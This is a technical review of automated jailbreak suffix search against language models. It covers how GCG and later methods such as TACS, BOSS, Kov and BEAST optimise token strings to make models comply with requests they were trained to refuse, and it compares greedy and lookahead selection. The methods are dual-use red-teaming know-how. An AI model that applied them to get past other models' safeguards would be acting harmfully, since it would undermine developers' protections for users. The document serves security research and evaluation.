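# Greedy and lookahead selection in adversarial search over text

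## How a search over tokens works and where it can go wrong

Adversarial search over text is the automated search for a short string that changes how a language model behaves. A program adds the string to an input, measures how close the model's output comes to a chosen result, edits the string and measures again. Security researchers mainly use such searches to test a model's safeguards by finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead the model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. Other uses listed in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source collection of these methods, include planting passages in a search index, studying a model's internal workings and recovering the prompt behind a generated image. *TROPT* treats all of these as the problem of finding the permitted string that minimises a loss, a number the program computes from the model's output.

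Nobody can solve that problem exactly, because a string of 20 tokens, each with tens of thousands of possible values, has far more combinations than any computer could try. Practical methods instead start from an arbitrary string and improve it a little at a time. Most are greedy, meaning that at each step they score a batch of small edits and keep the one with the lowest loss. Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the attack. Some argue that greedy selection is short-sighted and that a search should consider what later steps could reach. Others blame the loss, which may be a poor measure of what the attacker wants. There is also evidence that greedy selection works well enough. Part of the disagreement arises because people conflate several quantities that a search can fail to optimise.

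### The suffix, the target string and the loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It builds an answer one token at a time, and at each step it uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the usual jailbreak setting, the attacker takes a request that the model would normally refuse and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that is the only part the search changes.

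The attacker wants an answer that does what the request asks. Checking for this means generating a whole answer and having a person or a program assess it, which is slow and doesn't show which token to change next. The search therefore minimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It fixes a target string, the opening of a compliant answer, and looks for a suffix that makes this opening likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because they expected a model that has begun to comply to continue. They rejected a complete answer as the target because it would prescribe one wording where many would serve and would tie the suffix to a single request. A one-token target is too loose, because a suffix can make that token likely by getting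 the model to drop the request and talk about something else.

Write r for the request, s for the suffix and t for the target string, with tokens t₁ to tₙ. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target string:

L(s) = −log p(t | r, s) = −[log p(t₁ | r, s) + log p(t₂ | r, s, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | r, s, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

A lower loss means the target string is more likely. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.0 to about 37%. Many implementations divide the sum by n, which doesn't change how the suffixes rank as long as the target string is the same. Each term scores a token as though the model had already written all the target tokens before it, even if it would not have.

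After the search ends, a judge decides whether the model's answer counts as a success, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed. Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same target model, because the papers use different judges. In one of their two benchmarks, Zou and colleagues asked for an exact string, which they could check by direct comparison. In the other, they counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which sometimes required human judgement. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) counted an answer as harmful only if a keyword check and a trained classifier agreed that it was. *TACS* (Xiao, 2026) used the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

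### One step of GCG

Most work in this area starts from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG builds on two earlier methods. HotFlip (2018), as *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes it, picks a token and swaps in the replacement estimated from the model's gradients to lower the loss most. AutoPrompt (2020) uses the gradients to shortlist replacements for one position, then computes the loss for each. GCG does the same for all positions at once. With equal numbers of evaluations per step, Zou and colleagues obtained the exact target string from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

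A GCG step begins by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position of the suffix. For each position, the gradient gives an estimate of how the loss would change if any given token in the vocabulary were placed there. A single backward pass computes these estimates for all positions. GCG then keeps the most promising replacements at each position, 256 in the original settings, which gives 5,120 possible single-token edits for a 20-token suffix.

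The program then builds a batch of candidates, 512 in the original settings. Each candidate is the current suffix with the token at a random position replaced by a random choice from that position's shortlist. The program runs every candidate through the model, computes its exact loss, and starts the next step from the candidate with the lowest loss. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 500 steps require about 256,000 candidate evaluations. These evaluations account for nearly all of the computation, since each step takes one pass for the gradient and 512 for the batch.

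GCG also has a version for universal suffixes, which are meant to work on many requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all those already included, summing the losses over the included requests. It can also sum losses over several models.

In GCG as Zou and colleagues published it, the loss can rise from one step to the next, although the word "greedy" suggests otherwise. The algorithm takes the candidate with the lowest loss in the new batch without comparing that loss with the current suffix's. If all 512 candidates are worse than the current suffix, the search still moves to the best of them.

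Other versions of GCG behave differently. Liao and Sun describe GCG as continuing from the suffix with the lowest loss so far. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses the method to reconstruct a model's input from its output, gives a version that accepts an edit only if it lowers the loss. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source implementation, returns the best string of the run and can keep a buffer of earlier suffixes, though it doesn't by default. Other differences are smaller. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), HarmBench's implementation goes through the positions in turn instead of sampling them. The paper also describes a filter that discards edits whose text would split into different tokens when the model reads it back. So "GCG" in a table of results can refer to several slightly different searches, and whether a search can get stuck depends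 on which one the experimenters ran.

### An example with nine strings

A case small enough to write out in full shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose that the suffix has two positions and the vocabulary three tokens, A, B and C. There are nine possible suffixes, with these losses:

| | Second token A | Second token B | Second token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
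| First token B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| First token C | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Each step changes one token, so the search moves along a row or a column, and every suffix has four neighbours. The search starts at AA, with a loss of 4.0.

Greedy selection that accepts only improvements scores AB, AC, BA and CA and moves to BA, which has the lowest loss of the four at 3.0. From BA it can reach AA, CA, BB and BC, all of which have higher losses, so it stops. CB has the lowest loss in the table, 1.0, and is only two edits from the start, but the search never scores it. The search could have reached CB in two edits through AB (3.5) or CA (3.6), but it chose BA instead.

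Lookahead scores a candidate by what later steps could reach from it. A two-step lookahead from AA gives BA a score of 3.2, the lowest loss that one further edit could reach. AB and CA each score 1.0, the loss of CB, which is one edit away from either. The search therefore moves to AB or CA, and then to CB. Beam search, which carries several candidates forward at each step, also reaches CB. With a beam of two, it keeps BA and AB after the first step, then finds CB among the neighbours of AB.

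A rule that always moves to the best neighbour, even when that neighbour is worse than the current string, also finds CB. It moves from BA to BB, which is slightly worse, and then to CB. The published GCG algorithm uses this acceptance rule, so a search that follows it and scores every neighbour would not get stuck at BA. But the best neighbour of CB is CC, and the best neighbour of CC is CB, so the search then alternates between them. Li and colleagues report the same fault in real runs of GCG, which can alternate between two suffixes and waste evaluations because it doesn't check whether a suffix has come up before.

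Now suppose that CC is the only suffix that reaches the attacker's goal. Lookahead ends at CB, which has the lowest loss in the table, so the attack fails. A better search would not help, because no suffix has a lower loss. Testing every candidate scored during the search against the goal itself would help. Lookahead has scored all nine suffixes, since each is within two edits of AA, so a judge that checks them all finds CC despite its loss of 2.5. Testing more candidates helps only if the search has already scored one that works. The same judge would find nothing among the candidates from the search that stopped at BA, which scored neither CB nor CC, or among those from the first two steps of the beam of two, which scored eight of the nine suffixes, all except CC.

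The losses are invented, so they do not show how often a real search ends up in such a position. A real search also cannot look ahead so thoroughly. If GCG scored 512 further edits of each of the 512 candidates in a batch, a single step would need 262,144 evaluations, more than an entire run of 500 ordinary steps.

### Four gaps between a low loss and the attacker's goal

In the example the search knew the exact loss of every neighbour. GCG does not, and it relies on an estimate to decide which edits are worth scoring. Li and colleagues trace this estimate to a first-order Taylor approximation. If e is the vector by which the model represents a token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, then

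L(new) ≈ L(old) + g · (e_new − e_old)

The approximation is good when the two vectors are close together, but in a language model they usually are not, because the learned vectors are scattered. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) similarly notes that a gradient describes a gradual change, whereas replacing a token is a discrete one. The error has limited consequences because GCG uses the exact loss to choose among the candidates in the batch. A poor estimate can waste an evaluation on a bad edit or leave a good edit off the shortlist, but it cannot make GCG prefer the worse of two candidates it has scored. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) say in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that token attacks typically use gradients only for guidance.

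Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 search methods on four open models by the lowest loss each reached under the same cap on computation. One method, RAL, replaces the gradient with random numbers. Its average rank was about 5, against about 4.5 for GCG, a gap well below the 1.48 places their statistical test requires. The gradient made more difference in a closer comparison. PAL is the same method as RAL but uses the gradient, and its average rank was about 3, roughly two places better. HotFlip, which relies most on the gradient estimate, came last.

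A separate gap lies between the loss at the current step and the loss at the end of the run. The selection rule compares candidates by their current loss, but the attacker cares about the final loss, and the best candidate now need not lead to the best result later. This is what goes wrong at BA. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) notes that GCG-style methods score many substitutions at each step but usually give no more of the compute budget to the ones they reject, so the later value of those substitutions goes untested. The size of this gap therefore can't be measured from the log of an ordinary run, which records each rejected candidate's loss only at the moment of rejection. Measuring it requires continuing the search from some of the rejected candidates and comparing the losses at the end.

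Even a search that ended at the lowest possible loss could miss the goal, as with CB and CC. This gap nearly vanishes when the attacker wants one exact string, because the loss measures that string's probability. When the attacker wants a useful answer, a low loss can fail to produce one, and a useful answer can appear despite a high loss. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt produced the exact target in 25% of Zou and colleagues' string tasks but succeeded on 95% of the tasks that asked for compliance with a request. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a search can fall well short of its target string and still get what the attacker wanted.

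Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite case, in which the loss is low but the model refuses. Liao and Sun found that, for such suffixes, the loss on the first target token was much higher than on the rest. If the model opens with a refusal, the low losses on the later tokens don't help, because they were calculated as if the model had already written the target's opening. *Don't Say No* (2024) similarly reports that, among 50 suffixes sampled from the last of 500 GCG steps, the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate.

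Liao and Sun then tested the model with every candidate that GCG had scored, as the judge does in the nine-string example. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix with the lowest loss succeeded for 20%, while at least one scored candidate succeeded for about 77%. The requests that were broken had an average of about 12,300 distinct successful suffixes each, out of roughly 256,000 scored. On a second set of 100 requests, more than half of them chosen because they had withstood this same procedure, the two success rates were 1% and 16%. The improvement is large, but a request counts as broken if any one of about a quarter of a million candidates passes, so even a judge that rarely errs could wrongly mark a request as broken.

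The loss is still informative. In the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif, ranking the 14 methods by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by jailbreak success, with a correlation of 0.90. Methods that reach lower losses on average also tend to succeed more often, but within one run the suffix with the lowest loss can still be the wrong one to pick.

A poor proxy is easy to mistake for short-sighted selection. Xiao reports that after about step 350 of a 500-step run, GCG's loss kept falling while its success rate hardly moved, and attributes this to selection that looks no further than the current step. But the curves directly show that the loss no longer closely tracked success. A short-sighted search would end at a higher loss than it needed to, and Xiao's proposed alternative did not always have the lowest loss even though it succeeded more often.

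Attackers often want a suffix to transfer, meaning that it works on requests or models that were not used in the search. A low loss does not reliably predict transfer either. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines more than 1,000 suffixes, each of which GCG optimised for one request to Google's Gemma 2. Most of them worked on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%, even though all were optimised for the same kind of objective.

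The relation between loss and success on other models can even reverse during a run. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix against four open models together and measured its success on other models. The loss dropped steeply and transfer improved in the first half of the run, but in the second half the loss levelled off and transfer declined, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the models in the search. A suffix can also succeed more often on another model than on the source model, the one that supplies the loss. In Xiao's experiments, a GCG suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded for 30.8% of requests to that model, 1.5% on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 57.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose gradients the search could not access.

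## The view that picking the lowest loss at each step is short-sighted

In the nine-string example, greedy selection moved to BA and never scored CB, the suffix with the lowest loss. Researchers who call greedy selection short-sighted think that real searches miss better suffixes in the same way often enough to weaken the attack. In their view, the search already generates suffixes that would lead to a lower loss later, but discards them because another suffix has a slightly lower loss at the current step.

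Xiao argues most directly that picking the lowest loss at each step is short-sighted, in the August 2026 preprint that introduced TACS (Trajectory-Aware Candidate Selection). TACS proposes edits with a standard gradient-based method but changes the rule for choosing which candidate to keep. Its success rate on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 96.0%, compared with 20.5% for GCG. Xiao concludes that much of the remaining error in earlier methods comes from discarding promising candidates that were already in the batch.

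### Why the best next step can lead to a worse result

In a simpler setting, it is possible to prove that choosing the best next step leads to a worse final loss. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied how to choose the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts a neural network. They analysed a bowl-shaped loss whose gradient the optimiser observes with noise. Its expected value is

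E[L] = ½ Σᵢ hᵢ (mᵢ² + vᵢ + σᵢ²)

Here hᵢ is the steepness of the bowl in direction i, mᵢ is the average distance from the minimum, vᵢ is the variance of the optimiser's position, and σᵢ² is noise that no learning rate can remove. A small learning rate α damps the fluctuations vᵢ in the steep directions, so the loss drops at once. But in plain gradient descent each step multiplies mᵢ by (1 − αhᵢ), so a small α makes slow progress in the shallow directions. If hᵢ is 0.01, then over 100 steps a learning rate of 1 removes about 63% of the distance and a learning rate of 0.1 removes about 10%. A rule that picks α to minimise the loss after the next step therefore reduces α too early and finishes with a higher loss.

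Greedy choice is optimal when the gradient has no noise. For gradient descent without momentum, it is also optimal when every direction is equally steep and equally noisy. It fails when the gradient is noisy and the directions differ in steepness or noise. Looking a little further ahead may not fix this. When Wu and colleagues tuned learning rates for real networks to minimize the loss 100 steps later, the chosen rates were still too small by several orders of magnitude.

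The proof does not apply to GCG, which makes discrete edits and computes each candidate's loss exactly. Experiments are needed to tell whether token searches have the same problem, and there is some evidence that the path a search takes affects where it ends. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to find texts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Prompts optimised in parallel often reached drastically different final losses. Early choices that commit the search to a poor region would explain this, but so would differences between the starting prompts. *Breadth Beats Depth* reports that several GCG-based methods ended on suffixes with a much higher loss than other attainable suffixes.

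The evidence that GCG discards good candidates is stronger. Liao and Sun counted the successful suffixes that GCG had scored and also plotted the candidates at each step of one run. At every step, many suffixes succeeded despite having a higher loss than the one GCG kept, although suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to succeed.

But another of their experiments suggests that the attack sometimes fails because of which suffix it returns at the end, rather than the choice within each batch. They optimised a universal suffix on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and saved only the lowest-loss suffix at each step. On 30 other requests, the suffix with the lowest loss of the whole run succeeded for 23%, while for 83% at least one of the saved suffixes worked. The greedy search had found those suffixes without lookahead, but the attack did not return them. As with the larger pool, the second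 figure is inflated because a request counts as a success if any one suffix works.

### How TACS scores a candidate

TACS searches for a universal suffix. For each candidate a in the batch, it computes the current loss L_now(a), averaged over the training requests, and a second loss L_first(a), which covers only the beginning of the target string. It combines them with an estimate Δ₁(a) of how much the next step could improve on a:

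E(a) = L_now(a) + β L_first(a) − γ Δ₁(a)

A lower score is better, and β and γ are weights. Greedy selection already uses the first term. The second penalises suffixes that have a low overall loss but still let the model open with a refusal. Xiao says the search rarely recovers from such an opening within its budget. The third is the lookahead term, which can favour a candidate with a higher loss if it seems to leave more room for progress.

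With β = 0, γ = 1 and an exact Δ₁, the score would equal the lowest loss that one further edit could reach, which is the two-step lookahead from the nine-string example. BA has a loss of 3.0 and its best neighbour has 3.2, so Δ₁ is −0.2 and the score is 3.2. AB has a loss of 3.5 and its best neighbour has 1.0, so Δ₁ is 2.5 and the score is 1.0. The rule therefore selects AB, which leads to CB.

TACS estimates Δ₁ from gradient statistics for the position that a candidate edits and the token that it puts there, but Xiao gives no formula for the estimate. Computing Δ₁ exactly over new batches of the usual size would require scoring 128 further edits of each of the 128 candidates, or 16,384 evaluations per step in addition to the usual 128. The published algorithm computes one gradient per step, at the current suffix, before making any edits. That gradient estimates the effect of the candidate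 edit, but the effect of the next edit depends on the gradient at the new suffix, which TACS has not computed at this point. The lookahead term therefore simulates no future steps, and it works only to the extent that the old gradient remains informative after the edit.

The rest of the method limits how far the selector can follow this score. TACS turns the scores into a probability for each candidate, and builds a reference distribution over the same batch from a score without the lookahead term:

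π(a) ∝ exp(−E(a)/τ)

π_ref(a) ∝ exp(−[L_now(a) + β_ref L_first(a)]/τ_ref)

The temperatures τ and τ_ref set how strongly each distribution concentrates on its best candidates. The reference distribution represents a more cautious preference, meant to keep the selector from settling on candidates that look good only because of quirks in the batch.

TACS compares the two distributions using a discriminator, a small classifier trained to tell candidates drawn from π from those drawn from π_ref. Its inputs include the candidate's current loss, the spread of that loss across the training requests, the early-token loss and gradient statistics. The penalty is r(a) = exp(D(a)) − 1, where D(a) is the discriminator's output. Xiao calls this a chi-squared correction. The penalty is large for candidates that are much more likely under π than under π_ref. TACS keeps the candidate with the lowest E(a)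 + λr(a), where λ is another weight. During a warm-up period, before the discriminator has enough samples, TACS selects by current loss alone.

The penalty works partly against the lookahead term. If β_ref equals β and the two temperatures are the same, the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) is proportional to exp(γΔ₁(a)/τ), so the distributions differ only because of Δ₁. The penalty is then largest for the candidates with the largest lookahead bonus. This could be useful, since extreme values of a rough estimate are often errors. With these settings, however, the penalty would have no effect if Δ₁ were removed, because the two distributions would be identical. Xiao does not report the weights or the temperatures.

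### What the ablations show

Xiao optimised each suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on the standard set of 200. Every method had 500 steps, a candidate batch of 128 and a loss that covered two target tokens. The baselines were GCG and GJO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced GJO in *Guiding not Forcing* to improve the loss, but it still keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. The source model was either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Xiao also tried each suffix on seven other models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and includes two ablations, each a version of TACS with one component removed.

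| | GCG | GJO | TACS without lookahead term | TACS without penalty | TACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 as source | 20.5 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 89.5 | 96.0 |
| Average over seven other models | 10.6 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2 as source | 30.8 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Average over seven other models | 21.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 49.9 |

On Llama-3, TACS beats GJO by 34.5 points. Without the lookahead term it still beats GJO by 19 points, so more than half of the gain comes from something else. The lookahead term accounts for a larger share elsewhere. Removing it eliminates 7.6 of the 9.9 points TACS gains over GJO on the seven other models, and 10.3 of the 13.8 points it gains on Llama-2 itself.

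The early-token term is the obvious candidate for the remaining 19 points, but Xiao ran no ablation that removes only that term or adds it to GJO or GCG. If the two distributions used the same settings, the penalty would do nothing without Δ₁, and the Llama-3 results would split into 19 points from the early-token term and any other differences from GJO, 9 from the lookahead term and 6.5 from the penalty.

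An early-token term changes the score that the search uses but involves no planning, so a purely greedy search could use it too. With two target tokens, L_now is the average of the two token losses. If L_first is the loss on the first token and β is 1, the combined score gives that token three times the weight of the second. If most of the gain comes from this term, the result supports the view that the loss is a poor proxy.

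Even the points lost when the lookahead term is removed may not come from looking ahead. The gradient statistic could favour certain kinds of edit that happen to work well, or it could add variation that moves the search off a poor path. A control run could distinguish these explanations by shuffling the Δ₁ values among the candidates in each batch. The bonus would then have the same size and spread but carry no information about the candidate that received it.

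*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence on what variation alone can do. It tests T-GCG, which picks the next suffix at random, giving suffixes with lower loss a higher probability, and also adds randomness to the shortlist of replacement tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, T-GCG succeeded on 73.6% of requests and GCG on 68.7%, according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases. GCG's result had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and with GPT-4o as the judge the two methods were about equal. Doubling the parameter that controls the randomness of the suffix choice lowered success under both judges.

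This was a mild departure from greedy selection. At the better setting, the temperature was 0.005 times the loss. When the best candidate has a loss of 1.0, another whose loss is 0.01 higher is about 14% as likely to be chosen, and one whose loss is 0.05 higher has almost no chance. So the experiment does not rule out that choosing candidates with much higher losses could help, particularly if the search used a better method than chance to decide when to do so.

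Xiao's account of the loss curves also doesn't show whether TACS benefits from better planning or a better proxy. Xiao reports that TACS's success rate rose earlier and kept improving late in the run, while its loss was not always the lowest. Better planning could produce these curves if TACS ended with a lower loss than the other methods. A better proxy would explain them even if it didn't, because the selector would be choosing suffixes that work for reasons the plain loss does not capture. Xiao plots the losses of all three methods but doesn't give final values or say which method ended lowest.

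### How far the TACS figures can be trusted

The preprint has a single author, compares TACS with only two other methods, and does not report the number of runs or any measure of spread. Those omissions matter because results for the same method vary widely. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and their version of GCG averaged 31.5% on Llama-3 with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. With that much variation, a difference of 10 or 20 points from GCG could easily be due to chance.

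GJO was far more stable in their experiments than in Xiao's comparison, and it also performed much better. They report 85.2% on Llama-3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while Xiao reports 61.5%. Both papers used 20 training requests, 500 steps, a batch of 128 and two target tokens. Compared with the 85.2% figure, TACS's lead on the source model falls from 34.5 points to 10.8, and TACS without its lookahead term does worse than GJO. TACS has no lead on the seven other models, where its average in Xiao's paper and GJO's average in theirs are both 50.3%.

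The Llama-2 results have a more serious problem. Xiao's figures for TACS match, to one decimal place, those that Yang and colleagues published for GJO a year earlier, on the source model and all seven others. Two different methods that sample candidates at random would be very unlikely to agree on eight figures. In the GCG columns, three figures are also identical, and the other five differ by whole percentage points. An error in preparing the table could explain this, but the preprint doesn't mention it. The Llama-2 figures can't be used as evidence about TACS unless someone explains the match or repeats the runs.

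The Llama-3 figures on individual models differ between the two papers, so the same objection does not apply to them. They are the better evidence for TACS, but they come from one source model, released in 2024, and the models used to test transfer are about as old or older. Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded for only 4.0% of harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. A better selection rule might help on such a model, but TACS has not been tested on one.

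### An experiment that would isolate short-sightedness

Wu and colleagues used a comparison that would suit token searches well. They ranked learning rates by the loss after a given number of steps, then ranked them again after 50 more steps in which the learning rate decayed on the same schedule. Small learning rates did best in the first ranking and larger ones in the second, and the two rankings had little obvious relation.

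The equivalent for a token search is to branch from a single batch. The experimenter runs GCG, stops at some step and saves all the candidates with their losses. One branch continues from the candidate with the lowest loss, and others continue from candidates further down the ranking. Every branch uses greedy GCG with the same loss function, batch size and number of remaining steps. At the end, the experimenter picks a suffix from each branch by the same rule, records its loss and has the same judge test it on new requests.

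Let V_k(a) be the average loss k steps after the search keeps candidate a. Greedy selection is short-sighted if the candidate with the lowest loss now does not have the lowest V_k, and the difference between its V_k and the lowest one measures how much worse the greedy choice is. Varying k would show how many steps of lookahead a search needs. If the rankings change only after 100 steps, an estimate of the next step's improvement is unlikely to help.

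Final loss and final success can give different answers, which is why the experiment needs both:

| | Some of these branches succeed more often | No branch succeeds more often |
|---|---|---|
| Some branches end with a lower loss than the greedy one | Short-sighted selection costs the attacker successes | Selection is short-sighted, but a lower loss brings no benefit |
| All branches end with about the same loss | The loss misses something that affects success | Greedy selection is good enough |

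Each branch needs several continuations with different random samples, because one lucky run can make a poor candidate look good. The best of 15 alternatives will also tend to beat the greedy branch by chance, so the experimenter can use some continuations to pick the best alternative and fresh ones to measure it. The experimenter can test the lookahead term directly by adding the candidate that TACS would have kept and continuing it under the plain loss. If the term predicts later progress, that branch should end with a lower loss than the greedy one.

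The experiment would require a manageable amount of compute. Suppose the experimenter branches at steps 100, 250 and 400 of a 500-step run, takes 16 candidates each time and continues each of them five times. That makes 240 continuations averaging 250 steps, equal to 120 ordinary runs. *Breadth Beats Depth* reports 471 minutes for one GCG run on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, so the experiment would take about 39 days on one such card and less than a week on eight. The experimenter would need to repeat it from several initial runs before treating the result as general.

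The closest published work is *Breadth Beats Depth*, which proposes a method called BOSS. Instead of one run of 500 steps, BOSS makes ten runs of 30 steps from the same starting suffix, then picks four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps, which keeps the total at 500. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, success rose from 43.7% with ordinary GCG to 78.7% with BOSS. This fits the idea that a single greedy path commits too early, but BOSS also no longer uses average loss to choose which suffixes to continue and which to return. It first filters out suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests, then scores the rest with extra weight on the requests with the highest loss.

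Two ablations each use the new score for one choice and the average loss for the other. Success was 55.0% when the new score was used to choose which suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when it was used to choose the final suffix. The paper attributes the gain to using the new score for both. It also varied the number of initial runs with the total fixed at 500 steps, and transfer to other models was better with several runs than with one, often peaking at around ten. But more runs also give the new score more suffixes to choose from, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more runs from the effect of the new score. The paper doesn't include an ablation that keeps the ten short runs and makes both choices by average loss.

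## Search methods that look ahead or keep several options open

The most direct remedy for short-sighted selection is to try what could follow each candidate, but this requires too many evaluations. With a candidate batch of 128, two-step lookahead needs 128 + 128² = 16,512 evaluations per step, 129 times as many as greedy selection. Greedy selection uses 64,000 evaluations over 500 steps, which would be enough for fewer than four steps of two-step lookahead.

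Using smaller batches reduces computation, but the search then tries fewer edits. A search that scores 11 candidates and 11 continuations of each needs 132 evaluations per step, about as many as greedy selection. But it tries only 11 of the 5,120 first edits on GCG's shortlist, and it needs a gradient at each of the 11 candidates to propose the continuations.

An exact algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Functional Homotopy* that finding the best input is NP-hard without assumptions about the model, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Their proof, which builds a small network that encodes a logic puzzle, concerns the worst case and doesn't show that real models are this hard to search.

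Published methods therefore use substitutes that need less compute. Some estimate where a candidate will lead, or delay the choice between candidates, which addresses short-sightedness. Others reduce the noise in the gradient estimate that proposes edits, or add variety to the candidates. Many methods combine several of these changes, so it is easy to credit a gain to the wrong one.

### Rollouts and tree search

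A rollout scores a candidate by continuing the search from it for a while and recording the loss it reaches. If the continuation is k steps of greedy GCG, the average result is V_k(a), the quantity that the branching experiment in the previous section would measure. Rollouts address short-sightedness directly, and they have a theoretical advantage over other estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that choosing by the true value of a fixed policy gives a policy at least as good as the fixed one, whereas lookahead based on an arbitrary estimate has no such guarantee. The lookahead term in TACS is an arbitrary estimate. But the guarantee assumes exact values, and a single rollout gives only a noisy estimate of the average. Rollouts also take a lot of compute, since continuing each of 128 candidates once for ten steps would take about 164,000 evaluations,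 or 1,281 times as many as a greedy step.

Some methods for generating ordinary content also use short rollouts. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) describes a search for image generation that extends each partial sequence by a few sampled tokens before a verifier scores the resulting image. The rollout helps in that setting because the finished image is hard to judge from a partial sequence. A suffix search can compute the exact loss of every candidate, so a rollout would only add information about later edits.

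Monte Carlo tree search reduces the computation by continuing only some candidates. It builds a tree of possible edits and repeatedly walks down it, favouring branches that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. At the end of each walk, it adds a new node, estimates its value and updates the averages of the branches that led there. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) applies this to suffixes of eight tokens, generating each branch with one step of a GCG variant whose loss also penalises unnatural text. On Vicuna-7B, the tree search reached a lower loss than the GCG variant alone.

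This search looks several steps ahead, but it starts each branch from the best candidate in a random batch and discards the others, as greedy selection does. Branches from the same suffix therefore differ only because their batches differ. In the nine-string example, if every batch contained all four neighbours of AA, every branch from AA would lead to BA. The search also values a path by the discounted sum of the negative losses along it, which favours edits that lower the loss early over those that lower the final loss.

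The experiments are too small to show how much the lookahead helped. They cover five requests, and Moss matched the methods on a "comparable number of iterations" without counting candidate evaluations. The full Kov method adds a second tree search that uses scores for GPT-3.5's answers as feedback. It succeeded on all five requests to that model, compared with four for GCG and three with no suffix. The feedback, rather than the lookahead, could explain the difference. Neither method succeeded on the late-2023 version of GPT-4 that Moss tested.

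*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which applied tree search to image classifiers, notes that the search converges to the best solution once it has explored the whole tree. This guarantee is of no practical use here, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10³⁶ suffixes of eight tokens. There appears to be no published comparison of rollouts or tree search with greedy GCG at an equal number of candidate evaluations.

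### Learned value functions

A learned value function replaces the rollout with a prediction. A model learns from earlier searches which states led to good results, and the search ranks new states by the model's output. No published attack appears to do this for suffix tokens, but two recent papers use the idea in related settings.

*Value Probes* (2026) uses a value function to rank the branches of a beam search in red teaming, where the branches appear to be longer exchanges with the model rather than suffixes. It reports the highest judge score reached, averaged over 18 behaviours. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, an audit without beam search scored 0.51 with the same number of tokens. Beam search that picked branches uniformly scored 0.74, and ranking them with two versions of the value function raised this to 0.81 and 0.85. On the 12B and 27B models, the audit scored 0.57, unranked beam search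 0.72 and the value functions between 0.79 and 0.81.

About two-thirds of the gain over the audit therefore came from branching alone. Branching adds variety and gives more chances for at least one branch to score highly, which matters when the measure is the highest score. The further gain from ranking is less certain, because the confidence intervals for ranked and unranked beams overlap on all three models.

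Greedy search may fall short even when it uses a learned function to predict value. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) uses such a function to assemble a system of AI agents for each question. One strategy made whichever single change the function rated highest, as long as it improved the system. This strategy lost about 20% in mean accuracy because some components help only once later ones are added. Tree search with the same value function avoided this loss, but it also used a learned policy to propose changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead.

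### Beam search

Beam search in this field predates GCG. HotFlip used it in 2018 to combine several edits, and Wallace and colleagues used it in 2019 to build universal triggers, short strings that mislead a model on many inputs. Beam search delays the choice by keeping several candidates at each step, so a candidate that is slightly worse now can still be selected if later edits improve it. However, the search still ranks candidates by their current loss and discards any that rank too low.

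Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) use a beam without gradients in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. Their method, BEAST, does not edit a complete suffix. It builds one from left to right:

1. The target model proposes k possible first tokens, sampled from its own next-token probabilities, and each starts a beam entry.
2. For each entry, the model samples k possible next tokens, which gives k² candidates.
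3. BEAST scores the candidates by how likely they make the target string, keeps the best k and repeats the process until the suffix has 40 tokens.

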